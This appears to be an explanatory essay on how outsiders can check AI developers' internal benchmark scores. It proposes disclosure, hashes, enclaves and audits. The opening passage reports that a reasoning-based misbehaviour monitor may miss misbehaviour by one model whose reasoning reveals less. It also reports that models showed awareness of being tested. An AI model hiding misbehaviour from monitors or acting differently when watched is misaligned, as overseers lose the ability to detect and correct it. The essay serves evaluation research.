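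The monitor may have been worse at catching misbehaviour by Astra than by Sol. It relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor were less than half as likely to catch a serious case by Astra as one by Sol, there would be no improvement. That is a large gap to assume, since OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious without the reasoning, but a smaller gap could still account for part of the improvement.

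The replay wasn't perfectly realistic either, because an AI model simulated the responses of the software tools. When OpenAI had another model compare an original run with a replay and pick the original, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion can't account for awareness that a model doesn't write down.

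### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can also use their closed tests to check one another. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI ran safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, and this finding is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to report it. Anthropic also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated requests for help with serious crimes. OpenAI found that Claude was more vulnerable than OpenAI's own models to certain jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

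On OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time to avoid making false statements, so a model can achieve a low error rate by being unhelpful. The launch table for Astra gives hallucination rates of 4.2% and 12.2% but no refusal rates, so readers can't tell whether Astra became more accurate or just refused more often.

Swapping models makes it much harder for a developer to tune its model to the test, since the other company holds the tasks. The test harness can still skew the results. Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially on tasks with external tools. Each company also still graded its own test, so the exchange did less to check the tests than the models.

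## What developers report about their evaluations

OpenAI published the migration score without saying how many tasks the test included or which grader and harness it used. Four surveys of published AI evaluations suggest that such gaps are common, and that readers usually get too little information to repeat a score or compare it properly with another. But none of the surveys was designed to study closed tests, and some of their most striking numbers partly reflect how the researchers collected their data.

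### Missing settings

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results come from a shared database that draws on leaderboards, contributors and the logs of common testing programs.

For each result, their software checks whether the record includes the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. An outsider would need both settings to repeat the test. For tests of agents, the software also checks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

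| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one required setting | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Basic settings on record for developers' own results, on 180 pairs of model and benchmark that outsiders also tested | 0.0% |
| Basic settings on record for the outsiders' results on the same 180 pairs | 16.6% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
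| Groups of scores from several organisations that differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

Most of the results behind the 96.5% probably come from outsiders. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, for example, only 27 came from OpenAI. The 180 pairs are better evidence about developers, because in each pair a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark. The outsiders in those pairs reported only a sixth of the settings, and the developers reported none.

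The 0.0% may exaggerate the contrast. Testing programs can log the temperature automatically for the database to import, but a setting that a developer mentions in a footnote reaches the database only if somebody copies it there. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the database is incomplete and that the missing results probably differ from the included ones. They list FrontierMath as a test for which only OpenAI has reported a GPT-5 score, but this looks like a gap in the database, since Epoch AI also runs models on the test.

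A similar problem affects the researchers' finding that the median benchmark has only three of the 28 recommended documentation items (10.7%). Many of the items come from a separate collection of descriptions that covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has scores, those with a description have on average 93% of the items, and the rest have 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because two-thirds of the benchmarks aren't in the collection yet, and it is weak evidence of how well their creators documented them.

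The list of required settings is also short and omits the effort setting, which changed GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 11.3 points on OpenAI's COBOL test. Even if a developer supplied every listed setting for a closed test, outsiders couldn't repeat it without the tasks.

### When several organisations report the same score

The 51.9% in the table seems to show much more disagreement than Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond, where developers' scores were within three points of its own. Reuel and colleagues compare the highest and lowest scores that different organisations report for one model on one measure, and flag the group if the gap exceeds 5% of the scale, which is five points on a test scored from 0 to 100. None of Epoch's eight gaps on GPQA Diamond would be flagged, but the eight-point gap for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified would.

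On a small test, chance alone can change a score by more than the threshold. AIME 2025, a mathematics test, has 30 problems, so two extra mistakes in a single run lower the score by 6.7 percentage points.

Some of the disagreements may not be real, because the software has to work out when two names refer to the same thing and sometimes gets this wrong. When the researchers checked a sample of 200 names of each kind, it had correctly identified 98.3% of models, but only 86.7% of measures and 77.4% of benchmarks. One of the disagreements it flagged is over Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, another tester. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones.

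The researchers also report a much lower figure: only 7.2% of the about 900 pairs with results from more than one party have a disagreement. The denominators probably explain most of the difference. Several organisations reported the same measure in only 181 groups, so most of the 900 pairs apparently had no comparable scores to check. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, though wrong matches may inflate it.

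Neither figure shows that developers exaggerate. Many of the disagreements could be between two outsiders, and the researchers don't report how often the developer's score was higher. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, another mathematics test, range from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis, and neither organisation sells the model.

Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 6.1 points in the migration row, but organisations that measure the same model on the same public test often get scores that differ by nearly that much or more.

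### Which tests developers show at launch

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark they found in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They left out system cards and technical papers because they wanted to know which tests developers choose to show the public.

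Of the 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements, 146 (63.2%) appear in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appear in the announcement of only one model. Even the most common, AIME 2025, appears in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer who wants to compare two companies' models will often find few tests that both companies reported.

It isn't possible to tell from these numbers how long developers keep a test, because the data cover only one year. A test that first appeared in December had almost no time to appear again. But since many tests appear only once in a year, it is less suspicious that the migration test seems to be missing from OpenAI's later announcements. Developers may replace tests that have become too easy, or they may show whichever tests suit the new model. Baack and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because they see only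 the tests that developers chose to publish.

Developers wholly or partly built 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. OpenAI highlighted 10 of its own, and just over half of the 36 came out in 2025. At least one of them, HealthBench Professional, is not a closed test.

The survey may also have missed closed tests. The researchers classified each benchmark by what its creators had published about it, and each entry in their dataset links to the paper that introduced it. They don't explain how they handled internal tests that have no paper. If they left those out, the 36 understates how much developers rely on their own tests.

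The label a developer gives a test is a poor guide to its contents. LiveCodeBench's creators call it a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Readers can look up what LiveCodeBench contains, but they have only the label for the migration test.

Criticism of a test also seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam have answers that conflict with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that, and OpenAI still included it in Astra's launch table more than a year later. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that developers drop a private test when their own staff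 find faults in it.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

When developers launch a model, they usually publish a table comparing its scores with those of rival models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined where the rivals' scores came from in 40 technical reports on open-weight models. He chose the reports at random from 64 eligible ones linked in the documentation of a widely used software library, with each period represented in proportion to its number of reports.

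Only eight of the 40 developers ran all the rival models themselves under one setup. Another 20 apparently ran some of them, two ran none, and the other ten didn't make clear which they ran. In 22 reports, some or all of the rivals' scores came from other publications, which may have used a different harness or prompt. As the SWE-bench Verified results showed, changing the harness alone can change a score by more than ten points.

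Closed tests avoid this fault, because nobody else has migration scores that OpenAI could copy. The harness could still have suited some of the four models better than others.

Eight of the 40 reports include a third-party evaluation. This count misses tests that outsiders run later or publish elsewhere. For example, the report on DeepSeek V4 has no third-party evaluation, but CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and published the results itself.

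Even fewer reports include repeated measurements. Four describe more than one training run or give the spread of results across runs, and all four date from before 2024. This is understandable, because training a large model twice is extremely expensive, but it means readers can't tell how much of a model's lead over its rivals came from a lucky training run.

Türkoğlu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to classify the reports, and a third, Grok 4.7, to settle their disagreements. A program checked that each quotation the models cited as evidence was in the report, but no person has checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly. The first two models gave the same answer for 82 to 93% of the reports on the questions about rivals' scores and third-party tests. Because the samples are small, a few mistakes could noticeably change the count of 8.

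The sample also leaves out the companies that matter most for the migration row, because it contains no closed models, and so nothing from Anthropic and none of OpenAI's flagships. It could include only open-weight models with a linked paper. Of the 171 model designs in the library, 80 have no linked paper, and reporting on those is probably worse.

### When developers say nothing

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders reported on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders. Human reviewers scored each for detail on a scale from 0 to 3.

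| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation of the topic |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as "We check for X" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little explanation of the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result and put it in context |

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The migration row would get a 2 on this scale, since it gives a concrete result with little explanation. That is well above the developers' average, which is low largely because many reports omit whole topics.

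The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The researchers scored every release report on all seven topics and gave it a 0 for each one it didn't cover. They found the outside papers by searching for those topics, so a paper on bias was included because it had evaluated bias, and it was very unlikely to score 0. A fairer comparison would include only the topics each developer evaluated, and would probably show a smaller gap.

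The interviews in this survey are more revealing than the averages. The researchers interviewed ten anonymous people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that companies don't want to look bad on environmental costs, "so they just don't report anything". Reporting on those costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though companies had shown they could report them. This is direct, though anecdotal, evidence that companies withhold information that would make them look bad, as economic theory predicts.

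Outsiders filled some of the gaps in developers' reporting, but only where they could run their own tests. Just 8% of the release reports mention the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing about them either, because the developers hold the information. Outsiders face much the same problem when developers keep their tests closed.

This survey doesn't cover coding scores. It also shares several authors, including the lead author, with *EVALUATION CARDS*, so the two papers don't independently confirm that developers report less than outsiders do.

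### Why a missing detail is weak evidence against a score

All four surveys measure reporting, and a badly reported score can still be accurate. In the database behind *EVALUATION CARDS*, 95% of GPT-5's results lack at least one required setting. Yet when Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, the model scored only 1.2 points below the published result.

When nearly all developers omit a detail, its absence is only weak evidence that a score is inflated. Suppose 95% of developers with accurate scores leave out their settings, and every developer with an inflated score does the same. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that a score was inflated should raise that to only 10.5% on finding the settings missing.

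The omission does more harm on a closed test, even if it is no more suspicious there. An outsider who doesn't know the settings for GPQA Diamond can try some reasonable ones and see whether they reproduce the published score. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with the migration tasks, so whatever OpenAI leaves out of its description stays unknown.

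## Which disclosures would make an internal score checkable

OpenAI could make the database migration score much easier to check without putting any customer's records online. The table lists seven practices, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. (The exception is a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. It costs almost nothing, but it is of little use until an outsider can see the tasks.)

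| Practice | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish facts about the test | How much luck, effort settings and the harness could matter | Whether the facts are true and the tasks are sound | A paragraph of writing |
| Publish sample tasks and transcripts | What the test measures and how strict the grader is | Whether the samples are typical | Replacing the published tasks |
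| Publish a subset that anyone can run | Whether the developer ran and graded those tasks properly | Whether the closed tasks are similar | Replacing many more tasks |
| List all internal tests before seeing results | Whether the developer dropped the bad results | Whether it tried the tests before listing them | Bad results become visible |
| Publish a hash of the test in advance | Whether the developer changed the test later | Whether the test is any good | Almost nothing |
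| Let an outsider run the test | Whether the score is right | Whether the developer tuned its model to the tasks | Fees, staff time and some risk of leaks |
| Let an outsider audit the test and the process | How the developer built, used and selected its tests | Well-hidden deception | Perhaps $1 million or more |

### Facts about the test

OpenAI's footnote on its internal exploit test is a good example of the disclosure needed. In it, OpenAI gave the number of tasks and the turn limit that had cut Sol's score by about half. It also disclosed that the security flaws came from 13 releases of Chrome and that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Readers can therefore replace the comparison in the table with a fairer one, and they can see that 20 tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely.

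Readers who know the number of tasks can also work out that OpenAI must have run the test more than once, which it didn't mention. Sol's published score of 5.5% on 20 tasks equals 1.1 tasks. If each attempt was a pass or a fail and every task had the same number of attempts, there were at least ten attempts per task, because 11 successes in 200 attempts is the smallest combination that gives 5.5%. The footnote leaves some doubt, since OpenAI doesn't explain which limits it relaxed for Sol or how often Astra hit them.

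The same arithmetic gives a little information about the migration test. Claude Fable 5's 50.3% can't come from 100 pass-or-fail attempts, which would give 50% or 51%; it takes at least 143. If all four models had the same number of attempts, the smallest number that could produce all four published scores is 396. That could mean 396 migrations attempted once each, or 99 attempted four times each, which would leave a wider margin of error. If OpenAI averaged partial credit, this calculation doesn't apply. OpenAI could settle the matter in one sentence by stating how many migrations it used, how many times each model attempted them, and whether it gave partial credit.

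In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of what developers should disclose about their tests, after consulting 23 experts. They wrote it for tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemical and biological agents, but many of the items suit any test. The developer should state how many tasks there are and how it scores them, who wrote the grading criteria and who checked them, which version of the model it tested, how many times it ran the test, and the margin of error. If an AI model did the grading, the developer should name it and state whether anyone compared its grades with a person's.

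OpenAI answers none of the checklist's questions about how it built and graded the test in the migration row. Like the checklist, Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and procedure.

Some details are too sensitive to publish, such as grader code that contains the answers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these to an independent third party and printing that party's statement in the report. OpenAI could do the same with the migration grader.

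The checklist covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could fill it in perfectly for a bad test. The developer could also lie, but a false statement is riskier than silence because a former employee or a lawsuit might expose it.

Developers will probably be most reluctant to disclose how they used a test during development, but readers need that information to judge the score. If OpenAI tried forty candidate versions of Astra on the migration tasks, disclosing this would make the 63.9% score less impressive.

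### Sample tasks and transcripts

The label "Internal Database Migration Tasks" could cover anything from renaming a column to moving a bank's records off a mainframe. Three or four sample tasks would show what kind of work the tasks involve. If OpenAI also published transcripts of some successes and failures, readers could judge whether the grader is too strict and whether the models cheated.

OpenAI would naturally choose samples that make the test look good, so an outsider should pick them at random from a numbered list that OpenAI can no longer change. If a fifth of the tasks were faulty, a random sample of just 14 would include at least one faulty task about 96% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁴).

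Someone has to replace published tasks before models learn them. OpenAI can reduce this work by publishing tasks it has stopped using. Transcripts are harder to publish because developers often keep their models' full reasoning private. But OpenAI published abridged reasoning with Astra's proofs about prime numbers, and it could do the same for a few migrations. The commands the model ran and the final state of the database would be enough for most purposes.

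Ganhotra wants developers to disclose more than samples. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and would apply it to internal tests too. Developers would publish each score with the results of a manual review, any requirements that the tests assume but don't state, and the steps they took against leaks. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, developers would publish a second score for those alone.

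His examples show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported an internal coding evaluation that compared the model only with its predecessor. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, advertised its model Composer 2.5 with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

A second score, calculated after OpenAI's engineers had reviewed the tasks and removed the doubtful ones, would be particularly useful for the migration row. If Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 stayed near six points, faulty tasks would be a poor explanation for it. Customers would want to know if the lead fell to one point.

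### A public subset

OpenAI has released more than samples before. For *GDPval* (2025), its test of office work, it released 220 tasks with their instructions and reference files, and an automated grader. Outsiders can run those tasks without OpenAI's permission on any model they can access.

A public subset lets readers check the closed part indirectly. If OpenAI published separate scores for the public and closed parts, and outsiders could reproduce the public score, readers would have good reason to think that OpenAI had also run and graded the closed part competently. Readers would still have to assume that OpenAI treated both parts alike.

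The scores on the public and closed tasks should also be close to each other. But with 50 public tasks, 350 closed ones and a pass rate of about 60%, chance alone could separate them by up to 14.5 points at the 95% confidence level. Even with 220 public tasks, the margin is about 8 points. A public subset is therefore better for checking the developer's harness and grading than for checking whether the closed tasks are harder.

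Contamination will slowly raise scores on the public tasks, but comparing them with scores on the closed tasks gives a measure of it. If a new model improves much more on the public tasks than on the closed ones, it has probably learned some of the answers.

OpenAI seems to have been less open with GDPval v2, its internal successor to GDPval. OpenAI says v2 consists of long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. Outsiders can't use the 220 old tasks to confirm the gain OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 Astra on the new ones. If OpenAI released part of v2, they could start checking that gain immediately.

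### A list of tests fixed before the results

None of these practices would reveal a test that OpenAI ran and never mentioned. To address selective reporting, a developer would have to publish a list of its internal tests before it has the results, along with the settings and rival models it plans to use. It would then have to report its score on every listed test, including those where a rival did better.

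Such a list would also make readers suspicious when a listed test has no published score, so the developer would have a reason to publish even a mediocre one.

Medicine also uses registration as a remedy, and the effect of sponsorship on reported drug results shrank after journals began to require it. But registration is easier to enforce in medicine because hundreds of patients and doctors know about a large drug trial, so a company can hardly run one in secret and register it later. An AI developer can run a software test overnight, see the score and then decide whether to register the test.

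OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing the list of tests before it finishes training the model. Nobody can know the final model's scores at that point, although earlier versions would give the company a good idea. It would list any tests it invents later separately, with the date and the reason for adding them.

The main drawback of disclosing a list of tests is embarrassment, but a company would also lose some secrecy, because rivals could see from the list which products it is working on. OpenAI could leave the list with an outside organisation until launch day or publish a hash of it.

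### A hash of the test

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256.

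OpenAI could use a hash to show that it hasn't altered the migration test:

1. It puts the tasks, the expected results, the grader, the harness and the scoring rules in one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes it, with the date, before it tests the new model.
3. It runs the test and publishes the scores.
4. Later, it gives the file to an auditor, or to everyone once it has retired the test.
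5. The recipient calculates the hash again. If it matches the published one, the file hasn't changed since that date.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the two properties a commitment needs: hiding, which means outsiders learn nothing about the file from the hash, and binding, which means OpenAI can't later produce a different file that matches the hash. The random number is needed for hiding, because without it someone who had guessed the file's contents could confirm the guess by hashing it.

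This would let the auditor find out if OpenAI dropped the migrations that Astra failed or loosened the grader after seeing the scores. But the hash doesn't show that the tasks in the file are sound, that the models ran on them, that OpenAI reported the results correctly, or that it kept the tasks out of Astra's training data.

OpenAI could also publish hashes of ten versions of the test and later reveal only the version on which Astra did best. To check for this, readers would need to know how many hashes it had published and what each was for.

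*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company can rewrite. That seems unnecessary for one row in one table, since a dated web page archived by other people would do. In the paper's pilot study, AI models acting as graders changed some of their scores once grading was no longer blind, so OpenAI should disclose whether the migration grader could tell which model had done the work.

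Hashes can also hide the answers to a test. *Hashmarks* (2023) presents a protocol for testing AI systems without disclosing the reference solutions. This works well for questions with one exact answer, but two correct database migrations may arrange their tables differently, so their hashes wouldn't match.

### Letting an outsider run the closed test

OpenAI could give the migration tasks to a tester it trusts, under a confidentiality agreement. The tester could run all four models, choose the effort settings in advance, ask Anthropic how to configure Claude, and fill in the missing scores for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Astra still led by about six points, most of the doubts about OpenAI's harness and its choice of settings would disappear.

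To remove doubts about OpenAI's use of the test in development, the tester would also have to write some new migrations to the same specification, which would take longer and cost more.

OpenAI has already taken some of the risk of a leak. It tested two Claude models, so it presumably sent the text of the tasks to servers run by Anthropic or by a cloud company that hosts Claude. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that a tester who uses a developer's API shows its prompts to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts, but the tester has to trust the developer to comply.

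Technology can replace some of that trust. For *TRUCE*, a Microsoft research project, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a system that supports several ways of running a private test. They argue that companies could use such methods to test competing models on one another's internal benchmarks without revealing the models or the tasks.

One method uses a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks that signature before uploading anything, to make sure the software will release only the results.

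Rajore and colleagues found that the enclave added about 1% to the time per task on Llama 2 7B, a small language model. A purely cryptographic method, in which the two sides exchange scrambled data and neither has to trust a chip maker, took about 230 times as long as an ordinary run. It also required exchanging about 199,000 gigabytes of data for 5,153 samples. Enclaves are therefore more practical for now.

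Trask and colleagues tried an enclave on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using private safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks. In an earlier trial in 2024, the UK's AI institute and Anthropic had used only the tiny, obsolete GPT-2 and five rows of data.

The method fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers not to help Google. That is still much better than trusting Google alone. (Many of the paper's authors work at Google, which has an obvious interest in showing that its cloud is safe for this.)

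In principle, an enclave could certify that a particular model got a particular score on the migration test file with the published hash, which would close the largest gap in the hash method. But Anthropic would have to agree to upload Claude, and a migration needs databases, tools and perhaps hours of work, whereas the pilot used only prompts. And if nobody outside OpenAI ever read the tasks, the enclave would certify any wrong score that a faulty grader produced.

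### Auditing the company as well as the test

An auditor could read the tasks and check OpenAI's records, which should show how many internal tests it ran on Astra, which versions of the model it tried, and whether anyone tested Claude Opus 5.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers can tell a quick look from a thorough investigation. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes frontier AI audits. The costs below are estimates that Brundage and colleagues describe as very uncertain.

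| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, such as hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

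AAL-1 wouldn't help much with the migration score, because the auditors would largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they would interview staff, read internal documents and reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations. They could still miss a careful fraud, or problems in the tests they didn't sample. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

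A million dollars is a lot to spend on one row of a table, but a single audit could cover every internal test on the launch page. Many of the same people and tools probably also produce the safety scores, where mistakes do more harm. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for claims about safety and security, so an audit that followed their proposal could be excellent without examining the migration test.

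### How database companies policed their benchmarks

Database vendors had a similar problem forty years ago. Shanley (1998) describes it in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, written on behalf of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), the industry body that tried to solve the problem.

In the mid-1980s, vendors advertised their systems' speed on TP1, IBM's simulation of cash-machine transactions. TP1 left out the network and the time users take to respond, which inflated the results, and nobody supervised the tests. In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray published a more realistic test called DebitCredit, which required vendors to publish the full cost of the system next to its speed. (According to the TPC, Gray wrote most of the paper but credited it to "Anon et al".) Industry commentators praised the test, but vendors often left out its key requirements when they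 ran it.

Eight companies founded the TPC in August 1988. Its first test, TPC-A, followed in 1989. Vendors who wanted an official result had to publish their testing data in a "Full Disclosure Report". Rivals read these reports closely and soon began to complain about them. The council therefore set up a board to investigate challenges, and it could strike a result from the official list. In 1991 it adopted rules for advertising, which it sometimes enforced with fines.

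In April 1993, the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding an option to its database just to raise its score on the TPC-A benchmark. Oracle replied, with some justification, that it had followed the rules as written. The council that ran the benchmark never ruled on the accusation, but it banned any feature meant mainly to improve a benchmark result. Oracle withdrew all its TPC-A results by October 1994 without testing whether the option complied with the new rule. The council also began to require a certified auditor to approve each result before publication, because correcting a result months later did little for competitors that had already lost sales.

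Customers gained a standard way to compare systems, and vendors published about 300 results on TPC-A alone. But the best score rose more than a hundredfold over the life of the test, partly because vendors learned how to run it to their advantage, and Shanley admits that real performance didn't rise nearly as much. He also concedes that many customers and journalists thought the council was too soft on misleading advertising. Since he worked for the council, his praise for its auditors deserves more caution than these admissions.

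TPC-A was a public test with detailed reports and hostile readers, but these did not keep out Oracle's option. OpenAI's migration test is private, and OpenAI also competes in it.

Some database vendors restricted outside testing too. Oracle's licence terms forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. People in the industry call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, an American academic whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's software look slow. Such clauses let vendors publish their own favourable results and block customers from publishing unfavourable ones. If AI developers adopted them, independent tests with new migrations would become much less useful, because customers couldn't share what they found.

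### Whether any rule reaches the migration score

Most of the pressure for disclosure concerns dangerous AI, not product claims. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges are voluntary. Evaluators hosted by OpenAI might be able to find out how it ran the migration test, but they would have little reason to spend their time on it.

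State laws have a similar focus. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report on those risks when they release a new model. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the weaknesses of both laws, but even a much stronger version wouldn't apply to the migration score unless it covered ordinary product claims, because a bad migration can seriously disrupt a company's work without being a catastrophe in the legal sense.

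The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. McCaslin and colleagues note that tests of dangerous capabilities are a key part of the code. Its safety chapter covers large-scale risks, and developers send the detailed reports to regulators. The code doesn't require OpenAI to publish the number of migration tasks either.

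US advertising law is a better fit. Companies must have evidence for factual claims about their products before making them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that don't. In 2025, the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the tool mainly for academic writing, so it was only 53% accurate on general content in independent testing. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

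This law covers the migration score because it is a factual claim in an advertisement. OpenAI must be able to support the claim if the FTC asks, but doesn't have to publish the evidence. Workado made a promise about how well its tool worked in general, while OpenAI claims only that Astra scored 63.9% on OpenAI's own test. If Astra did get that score, the claim is true even if the test is a poor guide to real migrations. A seller that used the score to promise customers better migrations would take a greater legal risk.

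Rivals can also sue over false advertising in the United States. Anthropic has more reason than the FTC to investigate the table row, since two of its models lose in it. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce the tasks, but it would cost a lot of money just to learn how many there were.

### Leaks, cost and captured auditors

Developers have reasonable objections to some of these disclosures. The most serious is that tasks can leak. That justifies keeping the tasks secret, but not the basic facts about the test. Developers also already share sensitive material with outsiders they choose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several give many details of their evaluations to groups such as national AI safety institutes.

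Confidential code is harder to disclose, because OpenAI may have promised customers that nobody else would see their projects. It could replace the records with invented ones or ask the customers for permission. It could also have the auditors work on its premises or lend them monitored computers, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. If none of this is possible for some tasks, OpenAI could leave them out of the audit and publish a separate score for the rest.

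Disclosure also takes time and money. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes the week before a launch a bad time to start documenting a test. OpenAI could do most of this work much earlier, however, because the tasks and the grader exist before the final model does. Database vendors spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, on running TPC tests because the results helped them sell their products. A small AI company couldn't afford that, so it is reasonable to expect a decent footnote from every developer but audits only from the largest.

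The last objection is that auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and AI companies. They also want standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The people who promote auditing have interests too. AVERI, which promotes it, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit if audits became common, and some current and former employees of leading AI companies.

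These safeguards would help, but an auditor who wants repeat business will still be tempted to be lenient. The TPC also relied on its members, who could challenge any result and were eager to find mistakes in competitors' reports. AI developers could copy this cheaply, because nobody would need to pay competitors to look for mistakes. If OpenAI let Anthropic's engineers inspect how it had run Claude on the migration tasks, they would probably find any unfair setting within a day or two.

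## How much to discount an internal score

OpenAI hasn't published most of the details needed to check the migration score. Without them, a customer choosing a model can ignore the score, believe it until there is a sign of trouble, or discount it by a stated amount.

### Ignoring the score

Ignoring the score is simple and hard to game. A developer that publishes only the best three of its twelve test results gains nothing from a reader who ignores internal scores. If enough customers did the same, developers would also have a commercial reason to release their test tasks or let outsiders run them.

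LLM Reference, a website that ranks AI models, lists the 74.3% that Anthropic reported for one of its models on the public coding test DeepSWE, but it doesn't let developers' own figures affect its rankings.

This policy works for DeepSWE because an outsider will probably run it eventually, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the migration test. The policy also discards the most evidence in areas where outsiders test least. Reuel and colleagues found that about 15% of the reporting on agentic benchmarks came only from developers, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

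Leaving evidence out is also a judgement. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) re-examined a British review of a treatment for pregnant women. The reviewers had found eleven relevant studies but based their main conclusions on the two they considered most relevant. The paper argues that dropping studies on somewhat arbitrary grounds, then treating the rest as perfect, takes stronger judgements than adjusting all the studies for bias.

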